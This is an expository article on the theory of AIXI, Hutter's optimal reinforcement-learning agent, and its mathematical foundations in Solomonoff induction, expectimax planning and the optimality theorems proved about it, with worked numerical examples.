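# AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW: the theory of an optimal reinforcement-learning agent, and its approximations

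## The two parts AIXI was built from: universal prediction and optimal planning, to 1999

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a learning agent that starts without specific knowledge of its world and plans as well as its experience allows. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with systems that learn from rewards. The agent has unlimited computing power, and it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers study it as a theoretical upper limit, and some have built weaker agents based on it that can run.

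AIXI combines two older theories. Decision theory, in its 1950s form, specifies how an agent should act once it has a probability for everything the world might do next. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, supplies those probabilities for an agent that has none. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) suggests that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than the two combined. Hutter put Solomonoff's probabilities into the planning formula from decision theory. The name joins "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's model of the world.

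### Agent and environment

The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle t, the agent sends an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history h is the record of the exchange so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy π maps every history to an action. The environment μ gives the probability μ(eₜ | h aₜ) of percept eₜ after history h and action aₜ.

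In *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter, Legg (2008) gives an example in which the environment tosses two fair coins in each cycle. The agent's action is a guess at the number of heads, the observation is the actual number, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Guessing one head is right half the time, while guessing zero or two is right a quarter of the time each, so the best policy always guesses one. If the coins might be biased, a better policy counts past results and adjusts its guesses, which it can do because a policy has access to the whole history.

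The environment can also use the whole history in producing the next percept. Most reinforcement-learning methods instead assume the Markov property, under which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. In Hutter's framework, a password that appears in cycle 1 may open a door in cycle 1,000, even if nothing visible in cycle 999 hints at it. Every history therefore counts as a separate state, and no state ever recurs. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considered an agent with something like a video camera for input, which exchanges about 2¹⁶ bits with its environment per cycle and lives for 2³² cycles. About 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different exchanges are then possible in a single cycle. Such an agent cannot learn by trying every action in every situation, so it has to generalise from what it has seen.

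The goal of getting as much reward as possible is not yet precise, because rewards arrive at different times and which agent does better can depend on how far ahead one looks. Legg compares two agents. The first finds a reward of 0.5 at once and collects it in every cycle. The second explores for 90 cycles at an average reward of 0.1, then collects 1 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first agent has a total of 50 and the second has 19. After 1,000 cycles the first has 500 and the second has 919.

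The usual ways to settle this are to fix a horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts, or to discount future rewards. With discounting, a reward i cycles ahead counts αⁱ times its face value, for some α between 0 and 1. Other weights also work if their sum is finite. In Legg's example, the patient agent does better for any α above roughly 0.991. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then the expected sum of future rewards, either up to the horizon or with the discount. An agent with too short a horizon performs badly. Hutter's illustration is chess with a single reward at the end of each won game. A player that maximises only the next reward has no basis for choosing between moves for almost the entire game. Even if pieces counted as partial reward, it would still play very badly if it looked only one move ahead.

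### Planning when the environment is known

Suppose the agent has μ in full. Finding the best policy is then a matter of calculation, and the American mathematician Richard Bellman set out the method in the 1950s. It works backwards from the horizon. Write V*(h) for the best value attainable after history h. Then

V*(h) = max_{a} Σ_{e} μ(e | h a) · [ r + V*(h a e) ]

where r is the reward inside percept e, and V* is zero once the horizon has passed. In words: for each action, average over the percepts that might follow, adding to each immediate reward the best value attainable afterwards; then take the action with the highest average. For a horizon of two steps the formula unfolds into

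V*(h) = max_{a₁} Σ_{e₁} μ(e₁ | h a₁) · [ r₁ + max_{a₂} Σ_{e₂} μ(e₂ | h a₁e₁a₂) · r₂ ]

and longer horizons add further layers of the same pattern. This alternation of a maximum over actions with an average over percepts has the name expectimax.

The order of the operations matters, as a toy case shows. A prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The agent may open the left box, open the right box, or read a label that names the correct box. Opening either box ends the game. With a horizon of one step, opening a box is worth ½ and reading the label is worth 0, so the planner guesses. With a horizon of two, reading first is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, because the inner maximum comes after the first percept and can pick a different box for each label. A plan that ignores the label, such as "read, then open left", is worth only ½. Expectimax therefore values information exactly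 when it improves later choices, without any special rule for curiosity.

Hutter says this half of the theory is unremarkable. With finitely many actions and percepts, a finite horizon and a computable μ, a program can find the best action by searching the tree of possible futures. But even with ten actions, ten percepts and a horizon of ten steps, the tree has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths. The deeper difficulty is that a real agent rarely knows μ.

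Hutter notes that the probabilities in μ can mean either that the environment is truly random or that it is deterministic and the agent is unsure which deterministic environment it faces. Expectimax works the same way under both readings, so a planner can handle uncertainty about its environment just as it handles randomness, as long as this uncertainty is expressed as a probability distribution.

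### Programs as hypotheses

How to choose that distribution is an old question. Rathmanner and Hutter trace it from Epicurus, who held that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations, through William of Occam, who preferred the simplest, to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace. To update beliefs by Bayes' rule, one multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rule does not specify how to choose the priors.

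Giving every hypothesis an equal prior probability makes the priors depend on how the hypotheses are described. Legg considers a coin that may be fair, biased to heads or biased to tails. Equal shares give "fair" a prior of one third, but if the same possibilities are described as "fair" and "biased", its prior becomes one half. Equal shares are also impossible with infinitely many hypotheses. The data don't always settle the matter either. The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 fits the odd numbers, which continue with 9, but it also fits the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which continues with 33. Nearly everyone expects 9, apparently because the first rule is simpler. Researchers still lacked a measure of simplicity that applied to every possible rule.

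Solomonoff based the measure on computation. The abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposes assigning prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. Solomonoff had studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he exchanged views on induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. He first presented his results at a Caltech conference in 1960 and published the full version in a two-part paper in 1964, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*.

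A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run programs that imitate any other Turing machine, and an ordinary computer would be universal if it had unlimited memory. A program, p, is a string of bits, and ℓ(p) is its length. The universal machine chosen for measuring program lengths is called the reference machine, U. The theory requires its programs to form a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 00, 010 and 01100 meet this condition, but a code containing both 01 and 010 does not, because 010 begins with 01.

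If U's input is a sequence of fair coin flips, the probability that it begins with a given program p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), a factor of 1/2 for each bit. Since no program is a prefix of another, the sequence can begin with at most one program, so these probabilities sum to at most one over all programs (Kraft's inequality). The quantities 2^(−ℓ(p)) can therefore serve as prior weights for infinitely many programs.

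The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical string of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string itself can reproduce it. The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who arrived at it independently of Solomonoff. According to the obituary, Gregory Chaitin was a third inventor. No algorithm can compute K, because ruling out a shorter program can require knowing that it will never print x, however long it runs, and no general method can establish this (the halting problem). One can only approach K from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs that produce x.

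The Solomonoff prior of a string x adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all p for which the output of U begins with x

M(x) is the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips produces output that begins with x. The prior gives every hypothesis some weight, as Epicurus advised, and gives shorter ones more, following Occam. Legg gives the example of a one-line C program that prints ones for ever. A program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so its sequence has a far smaller prior probability.

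M is not quite a probability distribution, because M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x), even though the bit after x must be 0 or 1. Some programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing another bit, so their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. One cannot simply exclude these programs, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program has printed its last bit or is still working on the next one. Rescaling M would remove the shortfall, but M can be approximated from below by running more programs for longer, and the rescaled version loses this useful property. Most of the theory therefore uses M without rescaling.

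A case with only three programs shows how learning proceeds.

| Program | Output | Prior weight | Share before any data | Share after the data 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2 bits | 000000… | 1/4 | 8/13 | 0 |
| B, 3 bits | 010101… | 1/8 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| C, 5 bits | 011011… | 1/32 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

All three programs print 0 first, so the first bit changes nothing. The second bit is 1, which rules out A, even though A is the shortest program and started with the most weight. B and C predicted both bits correctly, so their weights keep their original ratio of four to one. The prediction for the third bit is therefore 0 with probability 4/5 and 1 with probability 1/5. If that bit is 1, only C remains, because a shorter program keeps its advantage only while it matches the data.

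Real environments often involve chance, and then data seldom refute a hypothesis outright. In another of Legg's examples a coin is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, with equal priors. Four heads in a row eliminate the two-tailed coin but only shrink the probability of the fair one, to 1/17. To cover such cases, the theory lets the hypotheses be probability distributions, and takes the complexity K(ν) of a distribution ν to be the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The weighted average of all of them is the mixture environment:

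ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), over all ν in the class

The class contains every computable distribution and every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. Leonid Levin developed this version in the 1970s. It agrees with M up to a constant factor, so most theorems hold for both. The same construction works when each ν also takes the agent's actions as input, and ξ can then replace an environment in the planner's formula.

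### How well the mixture predicts

Solomonoff's 1964 abstract admits that the paper contains few rigorous results. The theorem that made the theory's reputation came in 1978. Suppose that some computable distribution μ generates a sequence and that the predictor, ignorant of μ, uses ξ. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to each possible next bit, square it, and add over the bits. The expected total of these squared errors over the whole infinite sequence satisfies

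total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

(Legg writes the bound with an extra factor of one half, because he counts only the error in the probability of a 0.)

This holds because the sum that defines ξ includes the term 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), and its other terms are never negative. So ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x, and the natural logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most K(μ) · ln 2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction. The expected value of each term is at least the expected squared error of that prediction. The expected squared errors therefore add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2, however many predictions are made, so they must shrink to zero.

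The three programs above can be used to check the bound. If C is the true program, the mixture, rescaled to sum to one, gives the second bit of C's output probability 5/13, the third 1/5, and every other bit 1. The product of these probabilities is 1/13, which equals C's initial share of the mixture. The squared errors total about 2.04, below the bound of 5 × ln 2, or about 3.47, for a five-bit program.

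For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the ceiling on total expected squared error is about 693, however long the sequence runs. At most about 69,300 predictions can therefore have an expected squared error above 0.01. This is a strong guarantee for a predictor that requires only that the world be computable, and Rathmanner and Hutter say one can argue that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is solved. However, the bound limits the number of large errors without showing when they will occur. It also holds for a predictor that nobody can run, and no predictor that runs on a computer can match it. For any such predictor, one can construct a sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. That sequence is computable, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and choosing the less likely bit each time,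 and the predictor fails on it for ever.

The 1978 theorem also assumes that forecasts have no effect on what comes next. Someone who wrongly predicts a planet's position can try again the next evening with nothing lost, but an agent that opens the wrong box may not survive to try again. The theorem gives no guarantee against such mistakes.

### The choice of reference machine

Every quantity so far depends on the reference machine U, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. For any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that, for every x,

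| K_U(x) − K_U′(x) | ≤ c

The proof relies on U being universal, which means that some program makes it imitate U′. Placing that program in front of any program for U′ gives a program for U with the same output. The new program is longer only by the length of the imitating program, which does not depend on x. The same argument works with U and U′ swapped.

Legg and Hutter both conclude that K depends little on the machine. This is reasonable for long strings, since a difference of 1,000 bits is negligible next to a complexity of a billion bits, but for short strings the constant c can be larger than the complexity being measured. The theorem sets no upper limit on c across all pairs of machines, and for any string one can construct a universal machine that prints it when given a single bit. Even a 20-bit program that simulates one machine on another is enough to change a hypothesis's prior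 weight by a factor of about a million. K therefore measures simplicity only relative to a chosen machine, and there is no theorem that determines which machine to use.

Changing the reference machine does limited harm to prediction. It adds at most c bits to K(μ), and so at most c · ln 2 to the upper bound on the total error. For an imitator of 20 bits, that is an addition of at most about 14. With enough data, the predictor recovers from a poor choice of machine. An agent that acts on its predictions may not, because a badly chosen machine can keep it from ever collecting the data that would correct it.

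## Hutter's definition of AIXI, 2000

Expectimax finds the best policy only if the agent already knows the true environment μ. In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposed replacing μ with Solomonoff's mixture ξ. The agent plans with the same formula, using ξ(e | h a) in place of μ(e | h a), and makes no separate attempt to identify μ. Hutter thought existing reinforcement-learning methods were unsatisfactory. They worked when the number of states was small, or could be made small by treating similar states as one, and they had trouble deciding when to try something new and when to repeat actions that had brought high reward.

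Hutter later pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules define the problem completely, but would not do the same for driving a car. Nobody has written down a driver's environment in a form that a planner could search. AIXI is primarily a proposal for how to state such problems.

### The formula in one line

The mixture must first take actions into account. Each program q now represents one deterministic environment. Given q and the actions a₁…aₜ, the reference machine U outputs the percepts e₁…eₜ. The programs must also be chronological, meaning that each percept depends only on actions the agent has already taken. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a shorter account from December, Hutter (2000) describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. Each machine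 writes on the tape that the other reads and has a private working tape.

With m for the last cycle of the agent's life, the formula that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives for the action in cycle t is

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [ rₜ + … + r_m ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…a_m) = e₁…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where argmax picks out the action with the highest value, rather than the value itself.

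The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program that answers the actions a₁ to a_m with exactly the percepts e₁ to e_m. According to *Intuitive explanation of AIXI*, a program matches if its output begins with the required percepts, even if it prints more afterwards. The percepts before cycle t have already occurred, so a program must reproduce all of them to appear in the sum. A single wrong percept excludes a program permanently, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs this way.

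Each remaining program contributes its weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in the Solomonoff prior. Dividing these weights by the total weight of all programs that fit the past would turn them into conditional probabilities. Hutter omits this step because the total is the same for every action, so dividing by it would not change which action is best.

The programs are deterministic, but the formula also covers environments that involve chance. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin in every cycle. A program can simulate this environment by reading the results of the tosses from a list of bits at the end of the program. For n tosses there are 2ⁿ possible lists. Each makes the program n bits longer and so multiplies its weight by 2^(−n), which is the probability of that sequence of tosses. Together, the 2ⁿ programs behave like one random environment, and each new toss rules out half of those that remain.

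The bracket is the sum of the rewards in the percepts eₜ to e_m. It omits past rewards because no action can change them. The formula multiplies the total reward of each possible future by the weight of the programs that would produce that future.

The remaining part of the expression, on the left, is expectimax, with the maxima and sums in the order in which the actions and percepts will occur. The agent then takes the action aₜ, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation with a history one cycle longer.

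Because of the halting problem, no computer can carry out this calculation. The April paper also proposes a computable variant, AIXItl, which limits the running time and length of the programs it considers.

### The same agent as a mixture of probabilistic environments

The second form of the definition replaces the deterministic programs with environments that may be random:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_{ν} 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

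The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment takes as input. The sum runs over all chronological semimeasures ν that a program can approximate from below. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. Recent work usually starts from this form. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, allow any countable class of environments and any positive prior weights w(ν), and define AIXI as the optimal policy in the resulting mixture. Hutter's original agent is the case where the class contains all the semimeasures in the sum above and w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

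The two versions of ξ agree on every history to within a constant factor that depends only on the reference machine. One half of Hutter's argument generalises the coin example. For every ν, a program of about K(ν) bits turns random bits into percepts with the probabilities given by ν. Attaching every possible string of random bits to this program produces a set of programs with a combined weight of about 2^(−K(ν)) · ν. The other half is that the sum over programs is itself a chronological semimeasure of the required kind, so it is already one of the terms in the sum over ν.

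Theorems that ignore constant factors therefore hold for both versions. One of these is the 1978 prediction bound of K(μ) · ln 2, which still holds, up to an added constant, along the sequence of actions that the agent actually takes. But a constant factor can affect planning. If two actions have almost the same value, the two versions of ξ may rank them differently, and the two agents will then act differently on the same history.

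The bound also shows how a designer can give AIXI knowledge without changing the formula. In the December paper, Hutter suggests presenting the knowledge, z, in the first percept. K(μ | z), the length of the shortest program that specifies μ given z as input, then replaces K(μ) in the bound. If an environment has a complexity of 1,000 bits and a manual supplies all but 50 of them, the bound on the total error falls from about 693 to about 35, apart from the constant. Hutter concludes that the boundary between programming AIXI and training it is blurred.

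### Optimal on average, by construction

Let V_ν(π) be the value of policy π in environment ν. Expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, and ξ is a weighted sum of the environments, so the value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the environments:

V_ξ(π) = Σ_{ν} w(ν) · V_ν(π)

AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes the left side, so it also maximizes the right side. No other policy, computable or not, does better on average over the environments when each environment ν is weighted by w(ν). This property is called Bayes-optimality. It also holds after a history h. Multiplying each weight by the probability that its environment assigned to the percepts in h, then rescaling, gives new weights for which AIXI's remaining plan is optimal.

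The proof takes one line because the property is little more than a restatement of the definition. The property guarantees nothing about any particular environment, and it is a reason to favor AIXI only to the extent that the weights are good. Hutter wanted a stronger result. He expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no program could solve or learn problems significantly faster, measured in cycles. The April paper presents this as its main claim but does not prove it.

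His main evidence was that ξ's predictions converge to those of μ. He noted that this convergence is guaranteed only for the actions the agent takes. A planner compares those actions with others, and ξ can remain wrong indefinitely about the consequences of actions the agent never tries.

Hutter also gave two examples in which every agent must do badly in some environment. In one, there are two possible environments, and the first action determines all later rewards. In the first environment, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and action 1 leads to no reward at all, while in the second the consequences are swapped. An agent that has not been told which environment it is in will get no reward in one of them, whichever action it takes first. It would be unreasonable to criticise AIXI for this, but it does mean that no agent can do as well in every environment as one that knows μ.

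In his other example, one action out of N always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. The agent can only try the actions one by one, so in the worst case it makes N − 1 mistakes before finding the right one. Specifying one action out of N takes about log₂ N bits, so the number of mistakes can grow like 2^K(μ), whereas the bound on a predictor's total error grows only like K(μ). For about a million actions, or 20 bits, the agent can make about a million mistakes, while the bound on the predictor's total squared error is about 14, ignoring constants. Hutter concluded that no useful bound on an agent's losses could depend on the complexity of the environment alone. The properties he went on to prove, such as Pareto optimality, are weaker than universal optimality.

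### Exploration without a bonus

A reinforcement-learning agent has to explore, since it may otherwise settle for a mediocre action and never find a better one. Designers often add exploration by hand, for instance by making the agent act at random now and then or by giving it extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. AIXI's formula includes neither, and a class of only two environments is enough to show why it still explores.

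The agent has two actions, S (safe) and R (risky). S gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. R always gives a reward of 0 in environment 1, which has a weight of 0.8, and 1 in environment 2, which has a weight of 0.2. (Under the Solomonoff prior, a ratio of four to one would mean that the program for environment 2 is two bits longer.) The agent observes only its rewards and has a lifetime of m steps.

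If the agent only ever plays S, it collects 0.5m and learns nothing, because S pays the same in both environments. If it plays R first, the reward reveals which environment it is in. With probability 0.2 it receives 1, after which it continues with R and finishes with a total of m. With probability 0.8 it receives 0, after which it switches to S and collects 0.5 in each of the remaining m − 1 steps. The value of trying R first is therefore

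0.2 · m + 0.8 · 0.5 · (m − 1) = 0.6m − 0.4

| Steps m | Value of trying R first | Value of always playing S | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | S |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | S |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | S |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | tie |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | R |
| 100 | 59.6 | 50.0 | R |

An agent with five steps or more tries R, even though the expected immediate reward from R is only 0.2, because it can use the result to choose its later actions. Playing R in all five steps regardless of the result would be worth only 1.0. With five steps left, playing S once and then trying R is worth 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5, which is 0.1 less than trying R at once, because the agent has one fewer step in which to benefit from a good result.

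Discounting leads to the same kind of threshold. If the agent runs forever and discounts rewards by a factor α per cycle, it tries R exactly when α is above 0.75.

The example also shows what "optimal on average" means. Suppose m = 5. In environment 1, the agent tries R, receives nothing, and then collects 0.5 four times, for a total of 2, while a policy of always playing S collects 2.5. In environment 2, the agent collects 5 and always playing S again collects 2.5. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, the agent's average is 2.6, against 2.5 for always playing S. AIXI has the highest expected reward before the true environment is known, but here it earns less than a fixed policy in the more probable environment.

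In the December paper Hutter wrote that most, if not all, of the difficulties in balancing exploration against exploitation vanish with a long enough horizon or a general enough prior. The table supports his claim in this case, but the case is an easy one because a failed test of R loses half a point and has no further consequences. The result changes if a third environment punishes the agent forever after its first use of R.

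### What the definition leaves to choose

Hutter described the theory as parameterless. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI the first complete theory of AI and says it reduces the conceptual problems to computational ones. It compares AIXI to quantum electrodynamics, which in principle covers all chemical processes. But the formula determines every action only after someone has chosen its ingredients, and it also needs a rule for breaking ties.

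In the example with S and R, the choice of reference machine can determine whether the agent ever tries R, although Hutter expected the machine's influence to be slight. If environment 2 has weight w and environment 1 has weight 1 − w, the agent tries R only when m is larger than (1 − w)/w. This threshold is 4 steps at w = 0.2 and 99 steps at w = 0.01. If a different machine makes the program for environment 2 so much longer that w falls to 2^(−20), the threshold is about a million steps, and an agent with a shorter life never finds out whether R gives more reward.

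Hutter regarded the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice. A fixed lifetime is the simplest option, but people seldom know in advance how long they will run a system. Geometric discounting avoids a fixed end but introduces its own time scale. With α = 0.99, a reward 69 cycles away counts about half as much as one now. Hutter also considered weights that fall as a power of the cycle number. If the reward in cycle k has weight 1/k², the weight halves by about cycle 1.4k, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. He found this appealing because people rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived, but he was uneasy about building in any such limit from the start.

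Letting the lifetime go to infinity can leave the agent with no reward at all. In an example from the April paper, action 0 gives no reward, but after a run of n zeros the agent can collect n² rewards of 1 by playing action 1. An agent with 110 cycles to live does best to wait for 10 and collect for 100. With 10,100 cycles, it should wait for 100 and collect for 10,000. The best wait grows with the lifetime, so an agent with no last cycle waits forever and gets nothing. Hutter observed that an agent that knows μ exactly makes the same mistake, so the mixture ξ isn't the cause. A very long horizon also weakens the case for trusting ξ. His convergence result supports relying on ξ for the next h cycles only once the history is much longer than h, and an agent that always plans to the end of a long life doesn't meet this condition for most of that life.

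The sets of possible actions and percepts must be finite, or the maxima in the formula may not exist. Hutter suggested using a large, simple set, such as all strings of 2¹⁶ bits, and expected the exact choice to make no difference.

Rewards must be bounded so that their sums stay finite. Kim and Lee use rewards between 0 and 1 and multiply the discounted sum by 1 − α, which keeps every value between 0 and 1 too. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes AIXI's choices, but adding the same number to all of them can, because ξ is a semimeasure. In the one-line formula, a program that stops printing before cycle m contributes 0 to the expected reward, which is the lowest possible contribution when rewards range from 0 to 1 but the highest when they range from −1 to 0.

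## First results, 2000 to 2008: optimality theorems, a measure of intelligence, and a computable version

Hutter claimed in 2000, without proof, that AIXI was universally optimal. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved two weaker properties. Both concern π_ξ, the policy with the highest value in a weighted mixture of environments. They hold for any countable class of environments and any positive weights w(ν) that sum to one. AIXI is the π_ξ for one very large class.

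### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. The policy π_ξ has this property. If some policy π beat π_ξ in this way, the weighted sum of π's values would be larger than that of π_ξ, because all the weights are positive. But this weighted sum is the value in the mixture, and π_ξ has the highest value in the mixture by definition.

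Hutter also proved a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality. For every policy π,

Σ_{ν} w(ν) · [ V_ν(π_ξ) − V_ν(π) ] ≥ 0

so whatever a rival gains in some environments, after weighting, it loses at least as much in others. In the five-step example with a safe action S and a risky action R, a rival that always plays S gains 0.4 in environment 1 and loses 0.5 in environment 2, after weighting.

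The Solomonoff prior makes such exchanges very uneven. Suppose a rival policy earns one unit less than AIXI in an environment of 10 bits and no less anywhere else. It may then earn up to 1,024 units more in an environment of 20 bits, because that environment has 1/1,024 of the 10-bit environment's weight. AIXI can therefore do far worse than a rival in a complex environment, in exchange for a small advantage in a simple one, and still be balanced Pareto optimal.

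Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal agent but not sufficient to show that an agent is good. The condition turned out to be weaker than he thought, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of environments that AIXI uses.

### The self-optimising theorem

The other property concerns learning. A policy is self-optimising for a class if, in every environment μ of the class, its average reward per cycle approaches the best attainable average as the lifetime m grows:

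(1/m) · [ V*_μ − V_μ(π) ] → 0

Here V*_μ is the value of the best policy for μ, which an agent could follow only if it knew μ from the start. Hutter proved that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, then π_ξ is also self-optimising for that class. The proof requires only that such a policy exists, so the designer doesn't have to find it or build it into the agent.

The proof compares shortfalls. Let d_ν(π) = V*_ν − V_ν(π) be the reward that policy π misses in environment ν, which is never negative, and let π′ be the self-optimising policy that exists by assumption. Then

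w(μ) · d_μ(π_ξ) ≤ Σ_{ν} w(ν) · d_ν(π_ξ) ≤ Σ_{ν} w(ν) · d_ν(π′)

The first inequality holds because the sum includes the term on the left, and its other terms are zero or positive. The second holds because π_ξ maximizes the weighted sum of values and so minimizes the weighted sum of shortfalls. After division by m, the right side is a weighted average of quantities that each go to zero. If the class is infinite, some of these quantities may take far longer than others to do so. But a finite set of environments can carry all but an arbitrarily small part of the total weight, and bounded rewards limit how much each remaining environment can contribute. The average therefore goes to zero, and so does the shortfall of π_ξ in μ.

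The same inequality limits how much reward the mixture policy can lose in the example with S and R. Let π′ be the policy that tries R once and then keeps to whichever action gives more reward. It falls 0.5 short of the maximum total reward in environment 1 and reaches the maximum in environment 2, so its weighted shortfall is 0.4. The mixture policy can therefore fall short by at most 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.4/0.2 = 2 in environment 2, for any lifetime. Over 1,000 steps, the average shortfall is at most 0.002 per step. The shortfall in environment 2 can reach 2 when the lifetime is four steps, because always playing S then ties for the best policy under the mixture and gets a total reward of 2 in environment 2 instead of 4.

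Dividing by w(μ) weakens the guarantee. With weights of 2^(−K(μ)), it multiplies the bound by about a million for an environment whose complexity K(μ) is 20 bits. The theorem describes the average reward in the limit, but gives very little information about how much reward the agent receives in a lifetime of realistic length.

The first version also compares a series of policies, one for each lifetime m, rather than following a single agent as it ages. To remove this limitation, Hutter proved a second version with discounted rewards, in which one policy acts forever. The weights now change with the history, and the bound on the shortfall at cycle k divides by the current weight of μ. The bound would be useless if that weight fell to zero, but Hutter showed that this happens with probability zero when μ generates the percepts. The weight of μ is inversely proportional to the ratio ξ(history)/μ(history),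 and the expected value of this ratio under μ never rises from one cycle to the next. A standard theorem of probability then implies that, with probability one, the ratio converges to a finite value.

A theorem that one policy succeeds wherever any policy can needs examples of environments in which some policy succeeds. Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, which are environments with the Markov property in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent in such an environment can always recover from a mistake. If its lifetime is m cycles, it can act at random for about m^(2/3) of them, estimate from the results how each action changes the state, and then follow the policy that would be best if the estimates were right. With a lifetime of a million cycles, it would explore for about 10,000. Exploration takes up 1% of its life, and the remaining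 error in its estimates lowers its average reward by an amount of the same order. Both losses shrink as m^(−1/3), so making them ten times smaller takes a lifetime a thousand times longer.

The class includes bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown odds. Hutter said that sequence prediction, repeated games and some environments with hidden states also admit self-optimising policies, but he left the proofs for other work.

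For the discounted version, the agent must also become more patient as it ages. The ratio of each cycle's discount weight to the previous cycle's must approach 1, as it does with weights of 1/k² but not with geometric discounting. Under geometric discounting, the agent never reaches an age at which it can explore for a long period and lose almost none of its future discounted reward.

### Why the theorem does not reach AIXI

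AIXI's class contains every computable environment, and no policy is self-optimising for all of them. A pair of environments that Hutter called HeavenHell is enough to prove this. In each environment, the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none forever, and the action that leads to full reward in one leads to none in the other.

The best attainable average reward is 1 in both environments. Suppose that, with probability p, a policy begins with the action that is rewarded in the first environment. Its expected average reward is then p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, regardless of its later actions or lifetime. The two shortfalls, 1 − p and p, add to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly ½, and a fixed choice makes one of them 1. More experience does not help, because the agent must make the one choice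 that determines its reward before it has any information.

Short programs can generate both environments, so AIXI's class includes them and does not meet the theorem's condition. The theorem applies to agents that use the same formula with a narrower mixture, such as one over ergodic Markov decision processes. Hutter stated this limit clearly, and he thought the useful question was whether such an agent has each desirable property that some policy has.

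Hutter also considered a more lenient criterion, which counts how often AIXI's action differs from the one that an agent who knows μ would take after the same history. Under this criterion, the wrong choice in HeavenHell counts as one mistake rather than the loss of a lifetime's reward. If the fraction of mistakes goes to zero, AIXI has learned the environment asymptotically. Hutter claimed that AIXI can do this for every "relevant" environment, but he neither proved the claim nor defined relevance precisely.

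Irreversible choices also arise in practice. Hutter noted that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, which leaves it too little time to learn to recharge. He concluded that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive, as animals have reflexes or a protected childhood.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Hutter also used the mixture to compare agents. In his ordering, a policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks first by construction, but many pairs of policies cannot be ranked because each does better than the other after some histories.

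Legg and Hutter turned the ordering into a single number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

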